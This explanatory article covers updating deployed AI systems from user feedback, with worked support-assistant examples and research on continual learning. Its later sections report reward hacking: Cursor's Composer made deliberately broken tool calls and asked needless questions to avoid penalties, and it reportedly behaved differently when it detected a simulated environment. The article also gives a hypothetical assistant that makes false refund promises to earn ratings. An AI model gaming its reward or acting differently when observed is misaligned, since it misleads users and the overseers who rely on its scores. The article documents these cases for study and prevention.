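# Updating AI systems after deployment: feedback, triggers and safety limits

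## What it means to update a model after deployment

Updating a model after deployment means changing an AI system that people already use, based on what happened while they used it. The evidence can be a user's rating, a measured result such as a refund that went through, or an error that an engineer traced to its source. The change can be as small as a corrected sentence in a help document or as large as a new version of the model. Language models, which produce text, need updates, and so do conventional predictive models, which produce a score or a label, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. Developers build both from data collected up to some date, and the world keeps changing after that.

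A model turns an input into an output. It is one part of a system that also includes the instructions, documents, tools and interface around the model. A team can therefore change how the system behaves without changing the model, and often should.

A hypothetical customer-support assistant for an online shop handles 50,000 conversations a week and, at release, fails in 10% of them, or 5,000. Each failure costs the shop $4, so failures cost $20,000 a week. Retraining the model once also costs $20,000. Retraining that cut the failure rate to 8% would prevent 1,000 failures and save $4,000 a week, so it would pay for itself in five weeks if the gain lasted that long.

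### Weights, training and adapters

Most of these models are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. For a language model, the first and most expensive stage is pretraining on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as support conversations that ended well.

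In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Attempts are on-policy data only if they come from the version of the model being trained, which excludes logs from earlier versions. The coding company Cursor used most of these methods on one model, Composer 2.5. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor started with the published weights of another model, Kimi 2.5, and pretrained them further on a large dataset of code. It then applied reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own coding tool, rewarding both success and brief, elegant output.

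An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Transformer's explainer *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and puts its size at about that of a short phone video. Adapters work for small adjustments but fail for large changes of skill. Their advantage is that they leave the original weights intact. Training that changes the main weights can overwrite what the model already learned, which researchers call forgetting. A model can forget how to refuse harmful requests as well as facts, because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out, its refusal training is stored in the same weights as everything else.

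### Where a system can store what it learns

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) sorts learning during use into three levels by where the system stores what it learns.

An in-context update is held in the current conversation. A language model works from a context window, the text it can take into account at once, and every turn adds to it. If a customer mentions that a parcel is a gift and must not show a price, the assistant can take that into account in later replies, but the information is lost when the conversation ends.

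Storage-based learning keeps information between conversations without changing the model's weights. The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude, for example, condense past conversations into a profile of the user and insert it at the start of the next conversation, as the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes. Coding agents load a file of standing instructions at each session. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the context window. The shop's help articles are one such collection, so correcting an article changes the assistant's answers from the next conversation on.

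Parameter-based learning changes the system's parameters, usually the model's weights. The shop could fine-tune its model on a few thousand well-handled refund disputes, and the model would then handle such disputes differently without looking up a document. In Google's experimental Titans design, according to Transformer, a small memory module updates its own weights during use whenever the input is surprising, while the larger core model stays fixed.

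Transformer uses "learning" only for changes to a model's weights, so a chatbot that consults stored memories isn't learning in that sense. Pacchiardi and colleagues count changes to those memories as learning too. They describe a system's output as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the input and on an internal state, which can include earlier turns, stored memories and weights. If the state changes, the same question can get a different answer. This broader definition is more useful to anyone running a support assistant, because a false memory can mislead as many customers as a bad weight. It also means that a chatbot that remembers its users is not frozen, even if its weights never change.

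The levels differ most in how easily a team can undo a mistake. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay contrasts a harmful document, which an operator can delete, with a harmful pattern in the weights, which nobody can yet remove reliably. This slightly overstates the difference, because a team that kept the old weights can restore them, although it then loses every good change made since.

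### Measuring how far a model has moved

Suppose that, for one kind of complaint about damaged goods, the assistant offers a refund 90% of the time and a replacement 10% of the time. After an update the split is 80/20. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, puts a number on the distance between two such distributions. For each answer, take the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one; then average the results, counting each answer in proportion to its new probability:

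0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ −0.0942 + 0.1386 ≈ 0.044 nats

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero, and a move from 90/10 to 50/50 would come to about 0.51 nats, more than eleven times the 0.044 nats of the first change. Swapping the old and new splits in the calculation would lower the figure for the first change to about 0.037. Teams usually measure an updated model against a fixed earlier version, called the reference model. The divergence measures the size of a change, not its merit. The first change was an improvement if customers with damaged goods were better off with replacements.

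### How often the weights change

Under scheduled retraining, a team gathers evidence for weeks or months, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. Users never talk to a model that is still being trained. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which serves users with fixed weights for months until its developers train and evaluate a second version. An outside evaluation of the first version remains valid until the second is released.

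Frequent batch updates keep the same order of steps but shorten the cycle to days or hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a cycle of about five hours for Cursor's Composer. Short cycles keep the data on-policy or nearly so, but each round needs a lot of data because user behaviour is a noisy signal. Composer had billions of tokens (fragments of words) per round. The support assistant handles about 1,500 conversations in five hours, perhaps a few million tokens, and only some 150 of those conversations fail. Thirty-three retrainings a week at $20,000 each would also cost $660,000, to address failures that cost $20,000. Training a small adapter would be cheaper than training a full new version, but there would still be too little data.

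A system could also change its weights after every interaction. CodeBot would then adjust each time a programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion, and after six months its weights would differ from the ones that evaluators tested. The support assistant would go through 50,000 versions a week, and no team could test each one before the next customer wrote in.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude a provider's new releases and a user's one-off fine-tuning from their definition of continual learning, because neither is continuous and autonomous. Cursor's practice is hard to classify under this definition. The model learned from live use around the clock, but each version was fixed and had to pass tests before release. For someone evaluating such a system, having a fixed, tested version probably matters more than whether the process counts as continual learning.

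### Once through the update loop

The update loop is the repeated cycle of collecting feedback, changing the system, testing it and releasing it. It starts with a feedback source, which is anything observed in use that the team treats as evidence of how well the assistant did, such as a thumbs-down or a customer writing again about the same order. The team uses this feedback to select lessons, which are the assistant's attempts that the system should learn from. Some selections will be wrong. If the team accepts 1,000 conversations as successes but only 800 were, its lesson precision is 80%, and the other 200 are failures labeled as successes.

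The team also sets triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that start an investigation, an update, a pause or a rollback. Suppose the team sets one at a failure rate of 12%, and the rate climbs to 13%. That means 6,500 failures a week, and failures now cost $6,000 a week more than they did at release. The cause may be a distribution shift, meaning that the inputs, or the right answers to them, differ from those in the training data. A shift is harmful if it raises the error rate by more than a stated tolerance, here two percentage points.

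The team then looks for the cause and finds that the shop has cut its returns period from 30 days to 14, but the help article still gives the old figure. Someone corrects the article in ten minutes, without training the model. If the model had been bad at working out partial refunds, the team might instead have trained an adapter on correct examples.

Either change produces a candidate, an updated version that no user has used yet. If the weights have changed, the team will want to limit how much the candidate's answers differ from the reference model's. This is partly to reduce forgetting and partly to reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the feedback signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. For instance, an assistant that learns from customers' ratings might earn high ratings by promising refunds that the shop does not owe.

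The candidate must then pass a set of tests, called a release gate, before users get it, and a person has the authority to refuse it. A staged release gives it to a small share of users first. At 1% of traffic, the assistant's candidate would handle 500 conversations in a week, and the team would widen the share only if the results stayed acceptable. If they didn't, a rollback would return users to an earlier version of the whole system, including its instructions and stored notes, because old weights combined with notes written for the new ones would be an untested system.

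### Practice in late 2026

The weights of the large general-purpose chatbots mostly stay fixed between releases. In January 2026, Transformer described Claude's memory as a separate database that the model consults, and added that praising a model during a chat has no effect on its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave the same account of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that month, but cautioned that companies disclose little about how often they update them. Later that year, Pacchiardi and colleagues still described memory as a widely used feature and weight changes after deployment as a subject of research.

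Cursor was an exception but may no longer be one. In March 2026 it was updating Composer's weights from live use, as it had earlier done with Tab, its code-completion model. In August Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, now lists Grok among its models and no longer lists Composer, and on November 30 Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product had become Grok Build. Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7* describes a conventional numbered release, with a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning than Grok 4.6. It is unclear whether any part of the product still updates a model's weights from live use. Aigazine, a thin source, reports that an earlier Grok model, 4.20, followed a weekly cycle of collecting feedback and learning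 from it, though each version still went through a comparison test before release.

The machine-vision company MVTec has added a continual-learning feature to its software so that conventional models can adapt when conditions on a production line change, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June 2026).

In a laboratory experiment in November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a language model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers to maths problems. The model found an internal direction that separated finished answers from those that ran out of space, and weakened it. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen, according to Faisal's *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (2026). Unlike these maths problems, most conversations with customers have no known answers to grade against.

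Notes can help a fixed model considerably in the meantime. The essay *When Memories Get Good* describes a hypothetical model that uses half of its million-token context window for tasks. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model that inherits and compresses the notes.

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter article from the summer of 2026, counts more than 20 startups with some form of update loop at the core of their business. It expects memory and revised instructions to spread first, because they are cheap and reversible and a person can approve each change. It expects routine weight updates to follow where volume is high and feedback is clear, and names customer support as one of the most promising early markets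 for the whole approach. Support has the volume, but its feedback is less clear than the article suggests, because a customer who stops writing may have got an answer or given up.

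## Choosing feedback the model can safely learn from

Most support conversations end without feedback from the customer, so a team has to decide what else to count as evidence of success. Feedback sources differ most in who observes the actual result. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that a refund is on its way. The customer can say whether the reply was clear and polite, but only the payment record shows whether the refund was issued. A sincere thumbs-up at that moment can therefore reward the assistant even if the refund never went through.

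The table compares six sources for the support assistant. For the last row, we assume that a specialist with access to the order records checks twelve conversations an hour and costs $40 an hour.

| Source | Who observes the true result | Delay | Who is missing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings | The customer, as far as the conversation shows it | Seconds | Nearly everyone | Almost nothing |
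| Behaviour (accepting, editing, asking again) | Nobody directly; the team infers it from actions | Minutes to days | Customers who leave without acting | Logging |
| Written corrections | The customer, as far as the conversation shows it | One message | The satisfied, and those who give up | A model to read and use them |
| Delayed outcomes (returns, payment disputes) | The shop's own records | Days to months | Cases still open, and failures nobody reports | Linking records to conversations, and waiting |
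| Automated graders | Nobody, unless the grader can check the records | Seconds | No customers, but whole types of error | One model call per conversation |
| Expert audits | The specialist | Days | Everything outside the sample | About $3.33 per conversation |

Auditing all 50,000 conversations would cost about $167,000 a week, more than eight times what the failures cost. A team therefore audits a sample and checks the rest with a cheaper, less accurate method.

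### Lesson precision

Whatever the source, something has to turn it into a yes or a no for each attempt. This judge may be a fixed rule, a person or another model. Let π be the share of attempts that succeed, s the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. Out of all attempts, a share sπ become good lessons and a share f(1 − π) become bad ones. Lesson precision, P, is therefore:

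P = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

A judge with s = 0.6 and f = 0.05 accepts 60% of successes and 5% of failures. In an ordinary week, the assistant succeeds in 45,000 conversations and fails in 5,000, so the judge accepts 27,000 successes and 250 failures, a precision of 99%. If 2,000 of the week's conversations are disputed refunds and the assistant gets 15% of them right, the judge accepts 180 of the 300 successes and 85 of the 1,700 failures. Precision on disputed refunds is then only 68%, so nearly a third of the accepted conversations teach the model to fail. This is hard to see in the weekly figure because those 85 failures are a tiny share of the 27,250 conversations accepted that week.

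The formula is easier to use as odds: P/(1 − P) = (s/f) × π/(1 − π). This judge's s/f is 12. To reach 95% precision on disputed refunds, it would need an s/f of about 108, which means accepting only one failure in 180 if s stays at 0.6. If a judge accepts successes and failures at the same rate, precision is no higher than π. If it accepts failures at a higher rate than successes, precision falls below π, and the team would do better to train on everything.

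A bad update can also make the next one worse, because it lowers π, and a lower π reduces precision even if the judge stays the same.

### Ratings, and the customers who never give them

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. At that rate, a support assistant that sends 250,000 replies a week would collect about 250 hearts. On Meta's chatbot, the hearts clustered in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

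Han and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores responses for use in training, to predict how likely a response was to receive a heart reaction. It sometimes gave correct refusals low scores because people rarely give refusals a heart, and filtering the training data barely helped. The support assistant has the same problem when it correctly declines a refund outside the returns period.

Hearts are a reasonable check on how users will react to a release, but a poor sole basis for deciding what the model should learn, even if nobody tries to game them. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active a week or two later, although that doesn't show that the hearts reflected better answers. A model trained partly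 on predicted hearts earned up to 28% more of them in a live test, but its tone became bubblier and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

Ratings also suffer from selection bias, meaning that the people who respond differ from those who don't. Whether a team can correct for it depends on why they differ. Suppose the assistant's 50,000 conversations fall into two topics, and customers with refund questions are five times as likely to leave a rating as those tracking a parcel:

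| Topic | Conversations | True success rate | Share who rate | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 40,000 | 95% | 1% | 380 | 20 |
| Refunds | 10,000 | 70% | 5% | 350 | 150 |

Of the 900 raw ratings, 730 (81%) are positive, although the true success rate is 90%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by giving each rating a weight of one divided by the chance that a conversation of that type gets rated. A tracking rating then counts as 100 conversations and a refund rating as 20. The weighted positives are 380 × 100 + 350 × 20 = 45,000, which is 90% of the 50,000 conversations.

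The correction works here because, within each topic, happy and unhappy customers are equally likely to respond. If unhappy customers were four times as likely to respond as happy ones, thumbs down would rise from 20 to 80 for tracking and from 150 to 600 for refunds. The raw figure would drop to 52%, and weighting by each topic's new response rate would raise it only to 73%. For each topic, the team has only two numbers, the thumbs up and the thumbs down, from which to estimate three unknowns: the success rate and the response rates of happy and unhappy customers. For tracking, 380 up and 80 down are equally consistent with a 95% success rate where unhappy customers are over-represented and an 83% success rate where both groups respond equally often.

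Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, found the same pattern at larger scale. They took about 10,000 model answers with known quality scores, 62.5% of them good, and simulated users who rated only some. When users' likelihood of responding depended only on the topic, the raw average was off by 2.5 percentage points and the weighted average by 0.2. When unhappy users were up to ten times as likely to respond, the raw average was off by 36 points and the weighted average by 25.

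Their own method adds assumptions about how often happy and unhappy users respond, and came within 4 to 13 points across the settings they tried. The test was generous because the assumed response rate for happy users centred on 7%, the actual average in the simulation. Morandi and Viswanathan say an operator can read such figures off a dashboard. But a dashboard shows thumbs up per conversation, and converting that to thumbs up per happy user requires the success rate the team is trying to find. Auditing 500 random conversations gives that rate directly. If 10% of conversations fail, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way. The audit would cost the shop about $1,700.

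### Actions, and outcomes that arrive late

Politeness affects what customers do less than what they say. A customer who writes again about the same order within a week has probably not had the problem solved. Not writing again is weaker evidence that it was solved, because the customer may have phoned or shopped elsewhere instead. Accepting an exchange shows that the customer wanted it, but not that the warehouse sent it. When employees check the assistant's drafts before sending them, each edit provides a flawed answer and a better one, but a busy employee may also send a mediocre draft unchanged.

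Some evidence takes much longer to arrive. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines label latency as the time between when an example arrives and when its correct answer does. The latency can be zero, positive or, if the answer never comes, infinite. A bank learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder notices, and some cardholders never do. Teams can't wait forever, so they set an observation window, and any answer that would have come later is censored.

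*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) argues that delay, which engineers usually treat as a loss of data, is itself informative: a shopper who hasn't bought anything by day 7 is less likely to buy at all. The same reasoning applies to complaints. Suppose 60% of the assistant's failures lead to a second contact within seven days, 90% do so within thirty, and the rest never do. After a week, 3,000 of the 5,000 failures are visible, so a team that counts silence as success would report a failure rate of 6% instead of 10%.

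Waiting longer improves the training examples as well as the estimate. If the team accepts every conversation with no second contact, precision is 96% after seven days and 99% after thirty. For disputed refunds, it is 31% after seven days and only 64% after thirty, because so many of those conversations failed. But if the shop shortens its returns period during a month's wait, a conversation that was right when it took place will teach the model a rule that no longer applies.

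### Learning from what users write next

A customer who writes "I asked for a replacement, not a refund" gives more information than a thumbs-down, because the message contains the right answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% were further attempts at the same task with some feedback, and 5% were further attempts with none. Only 1.25% expressed praise, since satisfied people tend to leave.

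Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), turns the messages with feedback into training data:

1. The model rewrites its original reply in the light of the user's follow-up.
2. A reward model scores both versions, and the team discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower. Further filters remove unclear requests.
3. The remaining pairs, with the rewrite marked as better, train the model by direct preference optimisation, which works on comparisons instead of scores.

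For each pair, training tries to raise the following quantity, where p is a reply's probability under the model in training and p_ref its probability under the reference model:

log σ(β × [ln(p(rewrite)/p_ref(rewrite)) − ln(p(original)/p_ref(original))])

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the model responds to preferences. If training makes the rewrite twice as likely as it was under the reference model, and the original half as likely, the bracket rises from zero to ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39. The model also receives a short summary of the user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations, so it learns which users want which kind of answer.

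Opening requests have no follow-up to learn from. For these, a second version of RLHI generates 64 replies, has the reward model score them against the user's summary, and pairs the best with the worst.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rewrites and had another model compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after. In a small study with ten human judges, the trained version beat the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

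In a control run, the model wrote its new replies without seeing the original reply or the user's follow-up, and it still reached 46.3%. So roughly 14 points of the 19.5-point gain came from real requests, fresh attempts and filtering, and about 6 from the feedback itself. On reasoning benchmarks, RLHI raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users there were simulated and pointed to errors that human annotators had already found.

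In effect, an automated grader could reject any of the users' corrections. This filtering mattered most. Without it, the gain on the user-based test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had less success with similar data. They had a stronger model write new replies to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two smaller models on the results. With WildChat data, showing the stronger model the complaint raised both smaller models' scores on 80 short, hand-written questions. On longer questions from real users, it lowered one model's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and the other's from 51.7 to 31.8. They suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They had no reward model to filter out bad rewrites, which may explain much of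 the difference from RLHI.

They also found two problems with reading feedback automatically. Some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused, so praise can reward unsafe behaviour. A prompted language model also detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that learns from users' follow-up messages without rewrites or a reward model. The model computes the probability of each token in its original reply twice, first with the original context and then with the user's follow-up added. The training signal for each token is the natural logarithm of the second probability divided by the first. Suppose a customer asks for a yes or a no, gets a paragraph, and complains. If adding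 the complaint lowers a filler word's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the signal is ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and training makes that word less likely. If the follow-up is about something else, the two probabilities hardly differ and the model learns almost nothing.

Training on 14,000 conversations chosen for their feedback modestly improved Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. With randomly chosen conversations, it reached 50.7% and lost 0.6 points on difficult maths and coding prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour. It also can't teach the model anything the customer didn't know.

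### Automated graders and expert audits

An automated grader can assess every conversation, including those where the user left no feedback. But its errors are systematic, so more data will not average them out. A grader that reads only the transcript will accept a well-written false promise of a refund every time. Giving it access to the payment record is an easy way to remove that error.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to check graders against human judgement. After training on simulated tasks that included customer service, a model had started asking unnecessary follow-up questions in other conversations. The developers added one grader that penalised padding, such as needless questions, and another that penalised withheld content, such as unwarranted refusals. They gave less weight to the types of flag that human labellers agreed with less often. The model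 then asked fewer unnecessary questions.

Such checks need people who can establish what really happened. The team can measure the success rate by checking a random sample of all conversations, and precision by checking a random sample of accepted lessons. Checking 300 accepted lessons costs about $1,000, and if none of them is a failure, the team can be 95% confident that precision is at least 99%. It should draw a separate sample for each hard topic, such as disputed refunds, because a general sample would contain few examples.

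People also disagree about whether a message contains feedback. When two researchers in Liu and colleagues' study labelled the same conversations by hand, their agreement on this was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Kongsilp's 127 simulated lives

In most of this research, a model trains once or a few times. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied models that trained every night on their own work, in 127 simulated "lives" lasting 14 days to a year. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Training changed only a LoRA adapter.

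In most of the experiments the 0.6-billion model did 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge chose the lessons, and the adapter trained on them overnight along with recent older ones. An exam on 50 tasks that the model never practised gave a score from 0 to 100. The first experiment compared five conditions over 14 days:

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
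|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The benchmark's true score | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated user's reaction, read without error | 42 |
| Self | The model's own review of its attempt | 27 |
| Both | The same review, plus the user's words | 23 |
| None | No training | 14 |

Training mainly taught the model a narrow skill, pressing the "Buy Now" button. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and mostly ran out of steps in the others. After 14 days with the oracle, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Models that later collapsed had stopped pressing the button.

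Self-judging worked at first. By day 7, models that used only their own review averaged 55, and those that also used the user's words averaged 45. By day 14, every one had fallen below its day-7 score. Kongsilp then ran five models with the "both" judge for a year. They peaked at about 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year averaging 5, with three at zero. A single model with the oracle stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 to the end of the year.

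The adapter might have been at fault, so Kongsilp tried four designs with the "both" judge:

- one adapter that keeps training throughout
- one whose learning rate, the size of each training step, halves every four days
- a new adapter every two days, with the earlier ones frozen
- the same, with each new adapter smaller than the last

All four fell from between 46 and 53 on day 7 to between 26 and 38 on day 14. Slower learning and protected weights did not prevent the decline.

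The alternative was Kongsilp's "feedback sense", a separate, frozen judge that the model could not change. It reads the request, the user's next move and the user's words, but never the result, and it can abstain. Version 1 was trained on existing satisfaction labels and worked with users who reacted plainly. After 14 days, the models using it averaged 40, against 16 for "both", although with five runs each the gap could be chance. Each had accepted at most seven lessons, compared with about 250 for the oracle.

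Version 2 trained on labels from a larger model, and its users behaved more like people. Some of these users were polite even when the model failed. One asked for loafers, got nothing, and left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" Version 2 gave this farewell the top score. Two of its five models reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, having learned from one to three such farewells. After a change to how the model trained overnight, two of five models collapsed.

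Version 3 scores a reaction only if it first classifies it as a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of its five models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the oracle's 63, but the fifth collapsed after a single polite farewell.

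The four then dropped to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from about two attempts a day, compared with the oracle's 20. The small number of lessons is the obvious explanation, but version 1's models had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp proposes testing this explanation by limiting the oracle to two lessons a day, but has not yet done so.

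Across the 97 fourteen-day lives in which the model learned anything, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81, or −0.61 without the oracle's runs). This correlation is partly circular, as Kongsilp points out, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence because all the models started out about equal. Of the 20 that used a feedback sense, seven learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven ended at 3 or below, compared with none of the other thirteen.

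The last experiment is the closest to the support assistant. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the model handles airline and retail requests for a simulated customer, and success depends on a database that the customer cannot see. Version 3 correctly identified the customers' thanks, but 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failed tasks. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate across all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

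Kongsilp's measurements from before any training show why. On retail tasks, version 3 accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures. On airline tasks, it accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures. The larger model initially succeeded on 18% of retail tasks and 25% of airline tasks, so the formula gives a lesson precision of 65% for retail and 6% for airline. Accepting every airline conversation would have given 25%. In some airline tasks the right answer is to refuse, which may explain why customers sounded happier after failures. The acceptance rates are rough because version 3 accepted only 34 conversations in that test.

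Even with the oracle as judge, and therefore perfect precision, the larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 13%. Almost three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. It improved somewhat on those but got much worse at telecom support, which it never trained on. A team that accepts only successes will collect most of its lessons from the tasks the model already does best, so it also has to balance them by topic.

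All of these users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop ones. The labelling guide for version 3 contained an example almost identical to the farewell that version 2 had misjudged, so part of version 3's improvement on such reactions comes from the guide. Most conditions had only three to five runs. On WebShop, the oracle's models, unlike the rest, trained without second attempts at failed tasks, which may explain some of their lead. Larger models may judge themselves better and be less affected by a few bad training examples. The τ²-bench result is the most likely to apply to the shop, because it depends on customers being unable to see the database, which a larger model would not change.

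## How models game feedback and how users corrupt it

Once a model is trained on a feedback signal, the signal may no longer measure what it did before. Suppose customers ask a shop's assistant for refunds, and the payment system issues 90% of them and fails on the rest. Every customer rates the conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Replies that promise the refund get a thumbs-up 80% of the time, and replies that admit the payment failed get one 20% of the time. At release, the assistant wrongly promises the refund in 2% of the failed cases. The ratings then help indicate whether a refund went through. It did in 97% of conversations with a thumbs-up, but in only 70% of those with a thumbs-down.

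Now suppose training on these ratings teaches the assistant to promise the refund every time. Thumbs-up rise from 74% of conversations to 80%, but the share of customers who get a refund stays at 90%. That share is the same whether the customer gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, so the rating no longer carries any information about refunds. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It can happen without any intent to deceive, because the assistant makes a few false promises by chance, customers like them, and training makes them more common.

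Models game simulated feedback too. Composer 2.5 trained partly on tasks in which it had to rebuild a feature missing from a codebase. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Engineers can close such loopholes before any user is affected. Live feedback adds loopholes in the code that logs conversations and in the rules that turn a user's actions into a score. It also depends on users, whom a reply can mislead or flatter and who may have their own reasons to distort the feedback.

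### Cursor's live training of Tab and Composer

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. It handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

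0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training method estimates how to change the weights from the current model's own suggestions, and older suggestions would bias the estimate. Cursor therefore released a new version and collected fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the gain came from leaving out unwanted suggestions, which was the aim.

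Composer carries out whole coding tasks, and its five-hour live loop had more steps:

1. Software in the editor recorded how users responded to the model's work.
2. Data pipelines turned these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusted all of the model's weights.
4. The new version ran through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If it showed no significant regressions, Cursor released it.

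Cursor used live data because the person directing a computer is much harder to simulate than the computer itself. Federico Cassano, a Cursor researcher, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor also did so because the model can sometimes detect that an environment is simulated, and behaves differently when it does.

In live comparisons on Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and replies came 10.3% faster. They give no baseline rates or margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the reward was probably built on, so they could have improved partly because the model gamed the reward.

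Composer gamed its reward in two ways, one of which was to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so these calls avoided a penalty. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call isn't scored. Training never rewarded broken calls directly, but it made failed attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, outputs that were never penalized became more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

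The other hack was to ask needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so the model could avoid a possible penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage them however often the model asked, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, but it has not published the new formula.

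Both hacks exploited an outcome that the reward did not count. Tab's reward also gave zero for doing nothing, but that was the right score because a programmer is better off with no suggestion than with a bad one. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites other researchers who had a similar problem. They left attempts that exceeded the length limit out of training, and the model's outputs got longer too quickly.

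### Do users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that models have a harder time getting away with cheating in live use. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and object, so each hack becomes a bug report. This only works if users see the failure and the reward reflects their objection. Programmers saw all of Composer's needless questions, but Composer kept being rewarded for asking them until engineers noticed the falling edit rate.

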